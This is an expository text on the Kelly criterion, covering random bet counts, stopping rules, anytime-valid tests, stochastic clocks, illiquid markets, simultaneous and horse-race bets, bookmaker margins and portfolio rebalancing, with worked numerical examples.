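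A Kelly bettor who starts with $100 has about a 21% chance of finishing with less than that when the number of bets is geometric with mean 100, compared with 18% for exactly 100 bets. Median wealth is about $350 instead of $749, mainly because half of the random-length games end within 69 bets. Mean wealth is infinite because each further bet raises expected wealth by 4%, while the chance of stopping after each bet is only about 1%.

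### Growth per hour

A bettor who can choose between games should compare growth per unit of time. If a game offers λ bets an hour, log wealth grows by λ g(f) an hour. A game's speed doesn't change its Kelly fraction, but it does affect which game is better.

Typical wealth grows faster with a 55% coin tossed 100 times an hour than with a 60% coin tossed 20 times an hour. The Kelly fraction of the 55% coin is 0.1 and its growth rate is 0.0050 per toss, a quarter of the 60% coin's. Per hour, however, the 55% coin gives growth of 0.50 and the 60% coin 0.40, so typical wealth doubles in 83 minutes instead of 103. The 60% coin would need about 25 tosses an hour to match that growth. For small edges, growth per hour is close to λ times half the squared edge, so halving the edge requires four times as many bets for the same growth.

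Bets can come at irregular intervals. If the waits between them are independent and have the same distribution, the number of bets per hour approaches one divided by the average wait in hours, and long-run growth per hour is g(f) divided by that average. This holds even if the wait depends on the result. Suppose a winning bet on the 60% coin takes four minutes to settle and a losing one takes one minute. The average wait is then 2.8 minutes, so there are about 21 bets an hour, growth is 0.43 per hour, and the best stake is still 20%.

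The best fraction to stake changes if it affects how many bets the bettor is offered. The bettor should then maximise λ(f) g(f), the number of bets per hour times the growth per bet. Suppose a casino offers 100(1 − 2f) tosses of the 60% coin an hour. A Kelly bettor, who stakes 0.2, gets 60 tosses, and their expected log wealth grows by 1.21 an hour. The best fraction is about 0.148, which gives about 70 tosses and growth of 1.32 an hour.

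In a case like this, a small enough reduction in the stake always increases total growth. The growth curve is flat at the Kelly fraction, so a slightly smaller stake barely lowers growth per bet, while the number of bets rises in proportion to the reduction. By the same argument, a bettor who gets more offers by betting more should stake somewhat above the Kelly fraction. If the casino reacts to the size of the stake in dollars, a constant fraction is probably not best, because the same fraction is a larger stake for a richer bettor and attracts more attention.

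### Quitting while ahead

Many gamblers stop because of their results. The number of bets then depends on the tosses, but the formula for expected log growth survives under mild conditions. Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s that

E[ln(W_N / W_0)] = E[N] g(f)

also holds when the bettor decides after each toss whether to continue, provided that E[N] is finite and the decision uses only the results so far.

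The result can be proved one bet at a time. The bettor makes bet k only if they have not stopped earlier, which depends only on the first k − 1 results. The result of toss k is independent of those, so bet k changes expected log wealth by g(f) times the probability that the bettor makes it. Adding these probabilities over all k gives E[N].

Consider a bettor who stakes 20% on the 60% coin, stops after a win, and otherwise makes one more bet.

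| Results | Probability | Bets | Log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| win | 0.60 | 1 | 0.182 |
| loss, win | 0.24 | 2 | −0.041 |
| loss, loss | 0.16 | 2 | −0.446 |

This bettor finishes ahead 60% of the time, compared with 36% for someone who always makes two bets. But expected log growth is 0.0282 over an expected 1.4 bets, or 0.0201 per bet, the same as without the stopping rule. The rule makes small gains more likely by ending winning sessions early.

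Stopping rules can still make a bettor's records misleading. If this bettor calculates the growth per bet for each session and averages these figures over many sessions, the result is about 0.069, more than three times the true rate. Winning sessions are shorter, so a simple average gives each of their bets too much weight. Dividing total log growth by the total number of bets gives the correct figure.

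Both conditions on Wald's identity are necessary. A bettor who could stop just before the first loss would make 1.5 bets on average, with a log gain of 0.182 on each, but they would have to know in advance that the next bet would lose. The condition on the mean matters for a bettor who stakes the zero-growth fraction, about 38.9%, and continues until they are ahead. They will eventually get ahead with probability one, so their expected log gain is positive even though each bet has zero expected growth. This is possible because the expected number of bets is infinite. With a slightly larger stake, growth is negative and the bettor may never get ahead.

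A casino that throws out winning players also uses a stopping rule. This can reduce the number of bets they make, but not their growth per bet.

If the stopping rule depends only on the sequence of wins and losses, E[N] is the same for every fraction, so the Kelly fraction still maximises expected log wealth. If the rule depends on wealth, the fraction affects E[N]. For example, bettors with a positive growth rate who stop once they have multiplied their money by ten all finish with log growth of about ln 10. A higher growth rate only gets them there sooner.

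With power utility, the best stake is less robust to stopping rules. In the game that ends after a win or two bets, the best first stake for a square-root bettor is 36.8% instead of the usual 38.5%. The second bet raises expected utility but is available only after a loss, which makes a loss slightly less bad relative to a win. A loss is also slightly less bad for the cautious bettor with utility −1/W, which raises the first stake from 10.1% to 10.4%. With logarithmic utility, the chance to bet again adds an amount that does not depend on the first stake, so the best stake remains 20%.

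### Tests that may stop at any time

Statisticians use bets of this kind to test hypotheses without fixing the number of observations in advance. Suppose someone claims a coin is fair. A sceptic who suspects heads comes up 60% of the time starts with $1 and repeatedly stakes 20% of current wealth on heads at even odds. If the coin is fair, the bets are fair too, and expected wealth is $1 however the sceptic decides when to stop. The chance of stopping with $20 or more is then at most 5%, so reaching $20 is evidence against the claim.

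Koolen and Grünwald (2022), in *Log-optimal anytime-valid E-values*, prove this bound for every stopping rule that does not depend on future outcomes. *Game Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime Valid Inference SAVI* says that a researcher using a betting test may therefore stop "whenever and for any reason whatsoever". An ordinary significance test does not allow this, because checking the data repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises its error rate above the intended 5%.

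The sceptic's wealth is also a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results are under the two hypotheses. Heads multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and tails by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, the same factors that apply to a Kelly bettor's wealth. Koolen and Grünwald show that when the hypothesis under test specifies a single distribution, the likelihood ratio gives the highest expected log wealth under any stopping rule. For independent tosses, this agrees with Wald's identity, because each bet adds at most g(f*) to expected log wealth.

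The growth rate also determines how long a test takes. *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls* (Shekhar, 2025) cites a general lower bound on the expected number of observations. The bound is ln(1/α), where α is the permitted risk of a false alarm, divided by a measure of how far the true distribution is from the hypothesis. For the 60% coin tested against a fair one, this measure is the growth rate, 0.0201, so a test with α = 5% needs at least 149 tosses on average, and one that uses the Kelly bet needs at most 158 on average.

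Many hypotheses, such as the claim that a measurement has a normal distribution with unknown mean, include more than one distribution. The sceptic's expected wealth must then stay at or below $1 under every one of them. *The optimal betting wealth growth rate* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) finds the fastest growth that any betting strategy can achieve against such a hypothesis when the observations are independent and identically distributed.

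The usual benchmark for the growth rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the closest one in the hypothesis. Ram and Ramdas show that the best attainable rate can be lower, and give an example in which the benchmark is positive but no betting strategy has positive growth. The benchmark and the best rate are equal under extra conditions, such as when the hypothesis contains all its limiting distributions and no probability can escape to infinity. They also prove that the best rate is positive exactly when there is a test that controls the false-alarm rate and is certain to reject eventually.

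Freedom to stop at any time can slightly reduce expected log wealth when a hypothesis includes many distributions. Corenflos (2026), in *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes*, considers the claim that data are normal with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean, when the true standard deviation is smaller. A single betting process that is valid under every stopping rule must have lower expected log wealth than separate bets designed for each possible number of observations, and the loss by observation T grows like ln ln T. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the growing part of the loss is about 0.75 ln ln T, or 2.0 after a million observations. By then log wealth is about 318,000, so the long-run growth rate is unaffected.

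### A clock that runs at random speed

Trading in financial markets is far heavier on some days than on others. A stochastic clock models this by treating the total trading activity up to date t as a random quantity, S_t. This quantity never decreases as t increases, and it replaces ordinary time in the formula for wealth.

Lototsky and Pollok split betting into many small bets, as in the approach to continuous trading, but let a clock that is independent of the returns decide how many bets take place. As the bets get smaller, log wealth approaches

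ln W_t = ln W_0 + (fm − f²s²/2) S_t + noise

The noise is typically of order √S_t, so it becomes negligible relative to S_t as S_t grows. If the clock has independent, identically distributed steps with mean 1, then S_t / t tends to 1, and the growth rate is fm − f²s²/2, the same as with an ordinary clock.

Lototsky and Pollok also consider clocks that occasionally leap so far that the average step is infinite. Their example uses a stable distribution with a tail index α below 1. The clock reading then grows like t^(1/α) instead of t, so they divide log wealth by t^(1/α). The result approaches (fm − f²s²/2) S_1, where S_1 is random, rather than a fixed number.

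With α = 1/2, for example, doubling the time typically quadruples the clock reading. The luckiest quarter of bettors have at least 13 times the long-run log growth of the unluckiest quarter, even if all use the same fraction. But S_1 is always positive and does not depend on f, so the fraction m/s² gives the highest growth for every outcome of the clock.

This argument works for any clock S_t that is independent of the returns and grows without bound. The log of the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to that of a rival who bets a different constant fraction is a positive multiple of S_t plus noise of smaller order. The Kelly bettor therefore pulls ahead with probability one, although this can take a very long time if the clock is slow.

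### Does Kelly overbet when the clock is random?

Carr and Cherubini (2022), in *Generalized Compounding and Growth Optimal Portfolios Reconciling Kelly and Samuelson*, argue instead that with a random clock, the portfolio that grows fastest is not the one that maximises expected log wealth. Cherubini (2025), in *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk*, claims that the Kelly stake is too large, and that the error increases with the variance of the clock.

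In Cherubini's model, the log return in period i is s_i Z_i, where s_i is the result of the bet and Z_i is the clock's advance, with mean 1 and variance θ. If Z_i has a gamma distribution, the model is known as variance gamma and is widely used to price options. For an even-money bet, Cherubini maximises

G(f) = [1 − p(1 + f)^(−θ) − q(1 − f)^(−θ)] / θ

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/q)^(1/(1+θ))

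With p = 0.53 and θ = 0.5, the best fraction is 0.040, compared with a Kelly fraction of 0.06. Cherubini's version of the zero-growth fraction is about 0.08 instead of 0.12.

Apart from a constant, G(f) is the expected power utility of a single bet with h = −θ. Carr and Cherubini say that the gamma clock mimics power utility, with the clock's variance as the parameter. A bettor with utility −2/√W would therefore choose a stake of 0.040 on an ordinary coin. Cherubini finds it curious that with θ = 1, G(f) falls to zero exactly at the Kelly fraction. The utility is then −1/W, and a bettor with this utility is indifferent between betting the Kelly fraction and not betting.

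Kelly betting does not overbet in the following game with a random number of tosses. Suppose each period brings zero, one or two tosses of the 53% coin, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The number of tosses per period has mean 1 and variance 0.5, like Cherubini's clock. By the law of large numbers, the average number of tosses per period approaches 1. After 10,000 periods the total is 10,000 give or take about 70, so the randomness hardly affects growth. Wealth grows at 0.00180 per period for the Kelly bettor, who stakes 6%, and at 0.00160 for a bettor who stakes 4%. The Kelly bettor is ahead with a probability of about 84% after 10,000 periods and 99.9% after 100,000.

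Cherubini's derivation first averages final wealth over the possible clocks and then takes the Nth root, where N is the number of periods. This measures the growth of mean wealth, which lucky clocks can dominate. But the next step applies an inverse function that undoes the averaging over clocks and leaves the average of the s_i. The ordinary logarithm gives the same result for a clock with no randomness, so the two methods agree up to this point.

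They diverge when Cherubini treats 1 + f and 1 − f in the formula as wealth multiples already averaged over the clock. A win then multiplies wealth by e^(sZ), with s chosen so that the average multiple is 1 + f. Because the exponential function curves upwards, s must be below ln(1 + f). At f = 0.06, s for a win is 0.0574, which is below ln 1.06 = 0.0583. For a loss, s is −0.0628, which is below ln 0.94 = −0.0619.

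If wealth behaves like this, G(f) is the true growth rate, and Cherubini is right that staking 4% beats staking 6%, with growth of 0.00120 against 0.00090. This agrees with Kelly's rule, because G(f) is then the expected log return, and applying the rule to the actual wealth multiples also gives 4%. The overbetting comes from taking the logarithm of average results instead of actual results. The model also implies a strange kind of bet, since doubling the stake does not exactly double the profit or loss for a given advance of the clock.

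A random clock can also change the Kelly fraction by letting several price moves happen between decisions. Suppose a bettor on the 60% coin must let each stake ride for one or two tosses, with equal probability, without knowing which. The possible returns are +1, +3 and −1, with probabilities 0.30, 0.18 and 0.52, and the best fraction is 0.163 instead of 0.2. The same thing happens with a variance gamma share, whose price moves entirely in jumps. Variance gamma is a Lévy process, so the growth formula for prices with jumps already covers it, and the best fraction still maximises expected log growth.

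Cherubini also compares the gamma clock with an inverse Gaussian one, and concludes that the distribution of the clock makes a substantial difference. That conclusion seems to come from a mistake in the printed formula, which squares p ln(1 + f) and q ln(1 − f) when it should square only the logarithms. In the 53% example, the printed formula gives a best fraction of 0.048, but the corrected one gives 0.040, the same as the gamma clock to three decimal places.

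The dispute has practical consequences because estimates of θ for American share indices are large. Cherubini lists values from 0.38 to 0.73 and applies them to a stock-market example in which the Kelly investor holds 63.5% of wealth in shares. The recommended holding falls to between 37% and 46%, roughly the Kelly fraction divided by 1 + θ. An investor who dislikes large losses might well prefer these smaller holdings for their lower risk, but if the returns in the example are actual returns, holding less reduces long-run growth.

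In Cherubini's model, an investor who lived forever would know what growth rate to expect if the distribution of the clock were known, because the average of independent steps with mean 1 converges to 1. Cherubini claims that even this investor would not know, because the growth rate depends on the clock. That claim does hold for Lototsky and Pollok's heavy-tailed clocks.

### Trading only at random dates

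A random clock affects an investor differently when it determines when they can trade but not how the price moves. The price keeps moving while the investor waits, which changes the fraction of their wealth held in shares.

*Optimal Investment in Illiquid Market with Search Frictions and Transaction Costs* (Choi and Gang, 2021) studies an investor with logarithmic utility who can trade only at the times of a Poisson process, on average λ times a year. The share price follows geometric Brownian motion. As with fixed trading dates, the investor never borrows or sells short, however large λ is, because either could lead to bankruptcy before the next opportunity to trade.

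This limit most affects people who would otherwise borrow. With Thorp's estimates for the S&P 500, holding a fraction of 1 instead of 2.22 lowers growth from 11.6% to 9.9% a year, even if trading opportunities come every few minutes on average. Gassiat, Pham and Sîrbu (2018), in *Optimal investment on finite horizon with random discrete order flow*, prove that as trading opportunities become more frequent, the investor's expected utility approaches that of a continuous trader who also cannot borrow or sell short. Their model suits electricity markets, where bids and offers arrive at random and become more frequent as the delivery date approaches.

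For investors who would not borrow anyway, the effect is small. When there are no trading costs and opportunities are frequent, Choi and Gang's equation implies that the best fraction differs from f* by about

(2s²/λ) f*(1 − f*)(f* − ½)

This lowers the position when f* is below one half and raises it when f* is between one half and 1. A price change moves the fraction most when half of wealth is in shares, so starting a little further from one half keeps the fraction steadier. With a volatility of 20% and one opportunity a year on average, a best fraction of 25% falls to about 24.6%, and one of 75% rises to about 75.4%. An investor with f* = 0.5 makes no adjustment and loses only about 0.005 percentage points of growth a year.

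Random dates also change the effect of trading costs. With continuous access to the market, the width of the no-trade range is proportional to the cube root of the cost. Choi and Gang prove that with Poisson dates the width is proportional to the cost, so a very small cost barely widens the range. The investor trades too seldom for small costs to add up.

Markets that freeze in a crisis are more dangerous. Ludkovski and Min (2010), in *Illiquidity Effects in Optimal Consumption-Investment Problems*, model an investor who trades continuously until a freeze begins at a random time. The share price drops then, and the investor can't sell until the freeze ends, so all spending must come from cash. In this model, an investor with logarithmic utility should always hold less in shares than in a market without freezes.

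Most of the reduction usually comes from the drop in price. For a share with a drift of 2% above interest and a volatility of 20%, f* is 0.5. If a freeze comes once every ten years on average and cuts the price by 10%, the best fraction falls to about 0.24. The drops alone lower the average return by one percentage point a year. Without a price drop, short freezes hardly affect an investor with half their wealth in cash. They matter much more to someone who would otherwise hold nearly everything in shares, because that person could run out of money to live on before trading resumes.

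## Holding several positions at once

In early 1994, Thorp funded a sports-betting system in Nevada with $50,000. After 101 days of betting it had made $123,000, compared with an expected profit of about $89,000 based on its estimated edge. The system typically placed five to fifteen bets a day, sometimes on several games at once. A bettor with several open bets must choose some stakes before learning the results of the others, and can lose all of them in one afternoon.

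### Choosing the stakes together

Let f_i be the share of wealth staked on bet i and r_i the return on that bet. The list of stakes f = (f_1, …, f_N) is a vector, and f·r stands for f_1 r_1 + … + f_N r_N. One round of betting multiplies wealth by 1 + f·r, so the growth rate is

g(f) = E[ln(1 + f·r)]

Suppose the stakes can't be negative and can't add up to more than 1. The growth rate is still concave, so it has no false peaks. If the bettor keeps some cash, the best stakes satisfy

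E[r_i / (1 + f·r)] = 0 for every bet the bettor holds

E[r_i / (1 + f·r)] ≤ 0 for every bet with a stake of zero

The left-hand side is the rate at which growth changes as money moves from cash into bet i. If it were positive, the bettor should stake more on that bet. If it were negative, they should stake less, unless they have no stake to reduce. When the best stakes use up all the money, the zeros on the right are replaced by a positive number that is the same for every bet. The last dollar then adds equally to growth in every bet the bettor holds, and would add no more in any other.

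Dividing by wealth gives extra weight to outcomes in which the other bets lose. It may therefore be best to stake nothing on a favourable bet that tends to win and lose along with a better one, and to stake something on an unfavourable bet that pays when the others lose. But Busseti and colleagues prove that betting nothing at all is best only if no available bet has a positive expected return, because at f = 0 all the denominators are 1 and the conditions reduce to E[r_i] ≤ 0.

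### Two coins at once

Take two 60% coins that land at the same time, with correlation ρ between their results. Both win with probability 0.36 + 0.24ρ and both lose with probability 0.16 + 0.24ρ. By symmetry the bettor can stake the same fraction f on each, and a win and a loss then cancel exactly. The growth rate is

g = (0.36 + 0.24ρ) ln(1 + 2f) + (0.16 + 0.24ρ) ln(1 − 2f)

This has the same form as the growth rate of a single coin with a stake of 2f. Setting the slope to zero gives

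2f = 0.2 / (0.52 + 0.48ρ)

The last column of the table shows the growth of a bettor who ignores the correlation and stakes the usual 20% on each coin.

| Correlation | Best stake on each coin | Growth per round | Growth with 20% on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.357 | 0.0792 | 0.0603 |
| 0 | 0.192 | 0.0395 | 0.0394 |
| 0.5 | 0.132 | 0.0266 | 0.0185 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.0201 | −0.0024 |

Staking 20% on each of two independent coins does almost no harm. If the coins have a correlation of 0.5, the same stakes give slower growth than betting on only one of them. If the coins always land the same way, the two stakes amount to staking 40% on one coin.

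Thorp cites an estimate of 0.5 for the correlation between blackjack hands at the same table. For two even-money bets with small edges and correlation ρ, the best stake on each is about the single-bet stake divided by 1 + ρ. A player with two hands would therefore bet about two thirds of the usual amount on each.

Negative correlation allows much larger stakes. At ρ = −2/3, the lowest value possible for these coins, the two never both lose, and the bettor should stake half their wealth on each. Positions in securities can come even closer to a guaranteed profit. In 1983, Thorp's partnership bought $330 million of old AT&T shares and sold short $332.5 million of the new shares that were about to replace them, locking in the difference in price.

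### Bets in turn and bets together

Two independent 60% coins give total growth of 0.0403 when tossed one after the other and 0.0395 when tossed at the same time, a difference of only 2%. The difference arises because a bettor who sees the first result can stake 20% of their new wealth on the second coin, which is more after a win and less after a loss.

Thorp found that his simultaneous sports bets needed stakes only moderately smaller than those for single bets. Independent bets need larger reductions when there are many of them with large edges, because the stakes must add up to less than the bettor's wealth.

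| Independent 60% coins | Best stake on each | Total staked | Growth, all at once | Growth, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 20% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 38% | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.165 | 83% | 0.092 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 99.9% | 0.143 | 0.201 |

With ten coins, the best stake on each is half the usual fraction, and the bettor gives up nearly 30% of the growth available from betting on them one at a time. The bettor keeps only about 0.1% of their wealth in cash. About once in 9,500 rounds, all ten coins lose and only that cash is left. Few people would want to bet like this, even for the fastest possible growth.

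### A race with one winner

Some bets depend on each other in a simpler way, because exactly one of them wins. Kelly solved this case for bets on a horse race. If horse i wins, the bookmaker returns o_i dollars, including the stake, for each dollar bet on it. Suppose first that the bookmaker keeps nothing on average, so that π_i = 1/o_i add up to 1 across the horses and can serve as the probabilities implied by the odds.

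Dividing a sum among the horses in the proportions π_i returns the same sum whichever horse wins. This is equivalent to holding cash, so we can assume that the gambler stakes everything. If horse i wins with probability p_i and the gambler puts a share f_i of wealth on it, growth is

g = Σ p_i ln(f_i / π_i) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / π_i) − Σ p_i ln(p_i / f_i)

Each sum on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so

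g = D(p‖π) − D(p‖f)

The gambler controls only the second term, which is never negative and is zero only when f = p. So the best strategy is to bet on each horse a share of wealth equal to its chance of winning, whatever the odds. A gambler's wealth grows if their stakes are closer, by this measure, to the true probabilities than the bookmaker's odds are.

Verkes, in *Gambling*, gives an example with three horses that have winning probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and all pay 3 for 1. Dividing wealth among them in those proportions multiplies it by 1.5 if the favourite wins and by 0.75 otherwise. Growth is 0.0589 a race, or about 6%. Stakes of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would give 0.0385, and equal stakes would give zero.

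The advice to ignore the odds is less strange than it sounds. Betting a quarter of wealth on each horse is equivalent to holding cash, because those bets return the total staked on them whichever horse wins. The gambler therefore risks only the remaining quarter, which is on the favourite. The ordinary formula for a single bet gives the same answer, 1/2 − (1/2)/2 = 1/4.

Kelly's method also recovers the growth lost when two coins land at the same time, if the bookmaker accepts bets on the joint result. The four joint results are like four horses that each pay 4 for 1, and the best stakes are 36%, 24%, 24% and 16% of wealth. The gambler can get the same payoffs by staking 16% of wealth on each coin and 4% on a double, a bet that both coins win. Wealth is then multiplied by 1.44, 0.96 or 0.64, exactly as if the gambler had bet on the coins in turn.

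### What a tip is worth

Suppose the gambler receives a tip y before the race. They should now stake in proportion to p(x|y), the chance that horse x wins given the tip. Subtracting the best growth without the tip from the best growth with it gives

Σ p(x, y) ln[p(x|y) / p(x)]

The odds cancel. What remains is the mutual information between the tip and the result, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

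In the three-horse race, suppose a tipster says whether the favourite will win and is right 80% of the time. The gambler stakes fractions 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of their wealth on the three horses after a yes, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 after a no. The mutual information is 0.193, so growth rises from 0.059 to 0.252 per race, and typical wealth doubles in under three races instead of about twelve. A tipster who was always wrong would raise growth as much as one who was always right, provided the gambler knew the tips were always wrong.

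*Information Theory* (2013), a set of lecture notes, adds that the gain can't exceed the capacity of the channel that carries the tip. According to the notes, a horse's past results can also serve as a tip when its form carries over from one race to the next.

The same mathematics describes some bacteria. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny, 2023) presents a model in which growing cells double in number when no antibiotic is present and die when it is, while dormant cells survive without multiplying. The share of cells that grow is then equivalent to the fraction of wealth staked on an even-money coin toss. If the antibiotic appears in 40% of generations, the population grows fastest in the long run with 20% of its cells growing and 80% dormant. Cells that can sense the antibiotic are, in effect, bettors with information about how the coin will land.

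### When the bookmaker takes a cut

Bookmakers normally set odds whose reciprocals add up to more than 1. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) defines the bookmaker's margin as the amount by which this sum exceeds 1, divided by the sum. If each side of a fair coin returns 1.9 times the stake, the reciprocals add up to 1.053 and the margin is 5%.

Spreading money across all the horses now loses money, so the gambler has to hold real cash, and the odds matter again. Kelly's procedure is as follows:

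1. Rank the horses by p_i o_i, the expected payout per dollar staked.
2. For the top t horses, add up their winning probabilities to get P_t and the reciprocals of their odds to get S_t. Calculate (1 − P_t)/(1 − S_t) for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. Keep a share of wealth f_0 in cash equal to the smallest positive value.
4. Stake p_i − f_0/o_i on each horse for which this is positive, and nothing on the rest.

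A horse is therefore worth betting on when its expected payout per dollar exceeds f_0. Since f_0 is below 1 whenever the gambler bets anything, some of these bets may lose money on average. Here is an example with a margin of 5.9%.

| Horse | Chance of winning | Payout per dollar | Expected payout | Stake | Wealth if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 | 0.192 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.069 | 0.96 |
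| C | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.74 |

The ratio in step 2 is 1 with no horses, 0.857 with A and 0.738 with A and B. Adding C makes it zero, so the smallest positive value is 0.738 and the gambler keeps 73.8% in cash. A bet on B loses 4 cents per dollar on average, but it pays when B wins and the bet on A loses. Backing both horses gives growth of 0.0183, compared with 0.0141 for the best stake on A alone.

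A margin can also make a weak tip worthless. At odds of 1.9 on a fair coin, a bet must win 52.6% of the time to break even, so following a tipster who is right 52% of the time loses money on average.

Margins matter most for parlays, which combine several bets and pay only if all of them win. *Optimal Betting Strategies for Simultaneous Games* shows that if the bookmaker takes the same percentage margin on every wager, including parlays, then parlays can reproduce any set of separate bets and do better. But bookmakers usually multiply the individual payouts, so the margin grows with each bet added. With a 5% margin on each bet, the margin on a parlay of five is 23%.

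Whelan finds that even bettors who believe they have an edge should bet on each leg separately when each has less than a one-third chance of winning, and should combine at most two legs when the chance is between one third and one half. These thresholds hardly depend on the size of the edge or the bettor's attitude to risk. Actual parlays average five legs, and each leg typically has less than a one-half chance of winning, so their popularity is hard to explain as an attempt to grow wealth.

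### The rule for many small bets

When the bets are small, the best stakes have a simple formula. Let m be the list of mean returns and C the covariance matrix, a table whose entry C_ij is the covariance between the returns on bets i and j. Replacing ln(1 + f·r) with f·r − (f·r)²/2, and ignoring the squares of the small means, gives

g(f) ≈ Σ f_i m_i − ½ Σ f_i f_j C_ij

where the second sum runs over every pair of i and j. The slope with respect to f_i is m_i minus the sum of C_ij f_j over all j. Setting every slope to zero gives the equations C f = m, so

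f = C⁻¹ m

The rule is exact in continuous trading, where it extends the single-asset formula m/s² to several assets. If cash earns interest, Thorp subtracts the interest rate from each asset's mean return.

For two assets with volatilities s_1 and s_2 and correlation ρ, the first holding is

f_1 = [m_1/s_1² − ρ m_2/(s_1 s_2)] / (1 − ρ²)

This is positive only if the first asset's Sharpe ratio, m_1/s_1, exceeds ρ times the second's. Suppose two shares both have a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, with drifts of 8% and 3%. An investor following the rule puts 217% of wealth into the first share and takes a short position worth 33% of wealth in the second, despite its positive drift. An investor who can't sell short should hold none of the second share.

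The rule places no limit on the total stake. For independent 60% coins, it gives a stake of 20.8% of wealth on each, or 208% across ten coins. If all ten lost, the bettor would owe more than they started with. The exact conditions prevent this, because growth falls to minus infinity as wealth in the worst outcome approaches zero.

Thorp describes a real portfolio with the same problem. In 1997, his colleague Art Quaife calculated the best holdings for a company that could buy shares in Berkshire Hathaway, shares in a biotechnology firm called BioTime, and an S&P 500 fund. He based his estimates on 63 months of prices.

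| | No borrowing | Borrowing up to 50% of the value of the shares | Unlimited borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Hathaway | 63% | 150% | 626% |
| BioTime | 37% | 50% | 118% |
| S&P 500 fund | 0% | 0% | 1,261% |
| Treasury bills | 0% | −100% | −1,904% |
| Estimated growth per year | 0.36 | 0.62 | 2.10 |

A 5% fall across its holdings would wipe out the unlimited portfolio, and the index had fallen 23% in a single day in October 1987. Thorp called that portfolio a foolish choice, partly because prices jump and partly because the estimated mean returns were uncertain.

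The best portfolio without borrowing contains none of the index fund, even though scaling the unlimited portfolio down to 100% of wealth would put about 63% into it. An investor who can borrow freely wants the fund for its low risk, but for one who can't, each dollar in the fund replaces a dollar in something with a higher return. By Quaife's estimates, moving a little money from Treasury bills into the fund would add only about half as much growth as moving it into either of the other two.

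### Growth that neither asset has alone

Holding two volatile assets and rebalancing between them can make wealth grow even when neither asset grows in the long run. Claude Shannon demonstrated this in a lecture at MIT, which *Multilinear Superhedging of Lookback Options* (2018) recounts. His example was a stock that doubles or halves in each period, like the bet described earlier. Wealth kept half in the stock and half in cash grows by 5.9% a period.

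With two independent stocks of this kind and half of wealth in each, growth is nearly twice as fast:

| Result | Probability | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Both double | 1/4 | 2 |
| One doubles, one halves | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| Both halve | 1/4 | 0.5 |

The first and last results cancel, so the growth rate is ½ ln 1.25, or 11.2% a period. All of this growth comes from periods in which the stocks move in opposite directions. The investor then restores equal holdings by selling some of the stock that rose and buying more of the one that fell.

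Witte (2015), in *Volatility Harvesting*, derives a general formula. If two assets have the same mean return and volatility s, a portfolio kept half in each has a variance of s²(1 + ρ)/2. Compounding costs half the variance, so the portfolio outgrows each asset by

s²(1 − ρ)/4

In a continuous version of Shannon's two stocks, s = ln 2 and ρ = 0, so the formula gives 12% a period. *Super-Replication of the Best Pairs Trade in Hindsight* (2018) gives the same figure.

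The gain is much smaller for ordinary shares, at 0.5% a year with a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.5. Rebalancing can still turn decline into growth. For example, a rebalanced portfolio of two independent assets that each have a volatility of 30% and shrink by 1% a year would grow by 1.25% a year. But the assets' average returns must be positive (3.5% here), because no portfolio can grow faster than its average return.

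Witte stresses that rebalancing is not a riskless profit, because it leaves expected wealth unchanged when both assets have the same mean return. After ten periods with Shannon's two stocks, expected wealth is 9.3 times the starting amount, whether the investor rebalances or buys equal amounts and holds them. The rebalancer is ahead in about 75% of cases and behind in 24%. Buying and holding does better when one stock far outperforms the other, because the rebalancer keeps selling the better-performing stock.

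The comparison also changes if the assets grow at different rates, because in the long run a buy-and-hold portfolio grows as fast as its best asset. Suppose two shares grow at 2% and 4% a year, each with a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.5. A portfolio rebalanced to hold half in each grows at 3.5% a year, which is the 3% average plus the 0.5% gain from rebalancing, so it eventually falls behind the buy-and-hold portfolio. *Energy, entropy, and arbitrage* (2013) notes that academics and practitioners are often confused about when rebalancing beats a portfolio that weights shares by market value.

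*A Mathematical Study of the Excess Growth Rate* (Campbell and Wong, 2025) analyses the quantity behind these gains. For one period, the excess growth rate is the portfolio's log return minus the weighted average of its assets' log returns. It can't be negative, because the logarithm is concave, and it doesn't change if every price is measured in another currency.

Maximising the excess growth rate is different from maximising growth. If cash earns nothing and a share grows at 6% a year with a volatility of 20%, the excess growth rate is greatest with half of wealth in the share, but that portfolio grows at only 3.5% a year.

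Witte tested rebalancing on daily exchange rates between the dollar and nine other major currencies, from January 2000 to November 2015. In 30 of the 36 possible pairs, daily rebalancing beat an equal initial split that was never rebalanced. Each currency appears in eight pairs, so this is weaker evidence than 36 independent tests would give. Witte thought a profit of 0.1% or 0.2% a year after trading costs was feasible for some pairs, but for many others the costs would roughly equal the gain.

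### Why many bets are hard to compute

For N bets that each win or lose, the growth rate is an average over 2^N joint outcomes. Ten bets have 1,024 joint outcomes and 24 have nearly 17 million, which is about the practical limit for direct methods, according to Tepelyan and Lam. Soccer reaches that limit with fewer matches because each can also end in a draw. Fifteen matches have over 14 million joint outcomes, and Uhrín and colleagues note that dozens may be open for betting at the same time.

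Sampling outcomes avoids the need to list them all. Busseti and colleagues draw a set of returns at random, change each stake by a small multiple of r_i/(1 + f·r), bring the stakes back within their limits if necessary, and repeat. The running average of the stakes converges to the best stakes. The method can be slow, but it works for dependent bets and for returns with infinitely many possible values.

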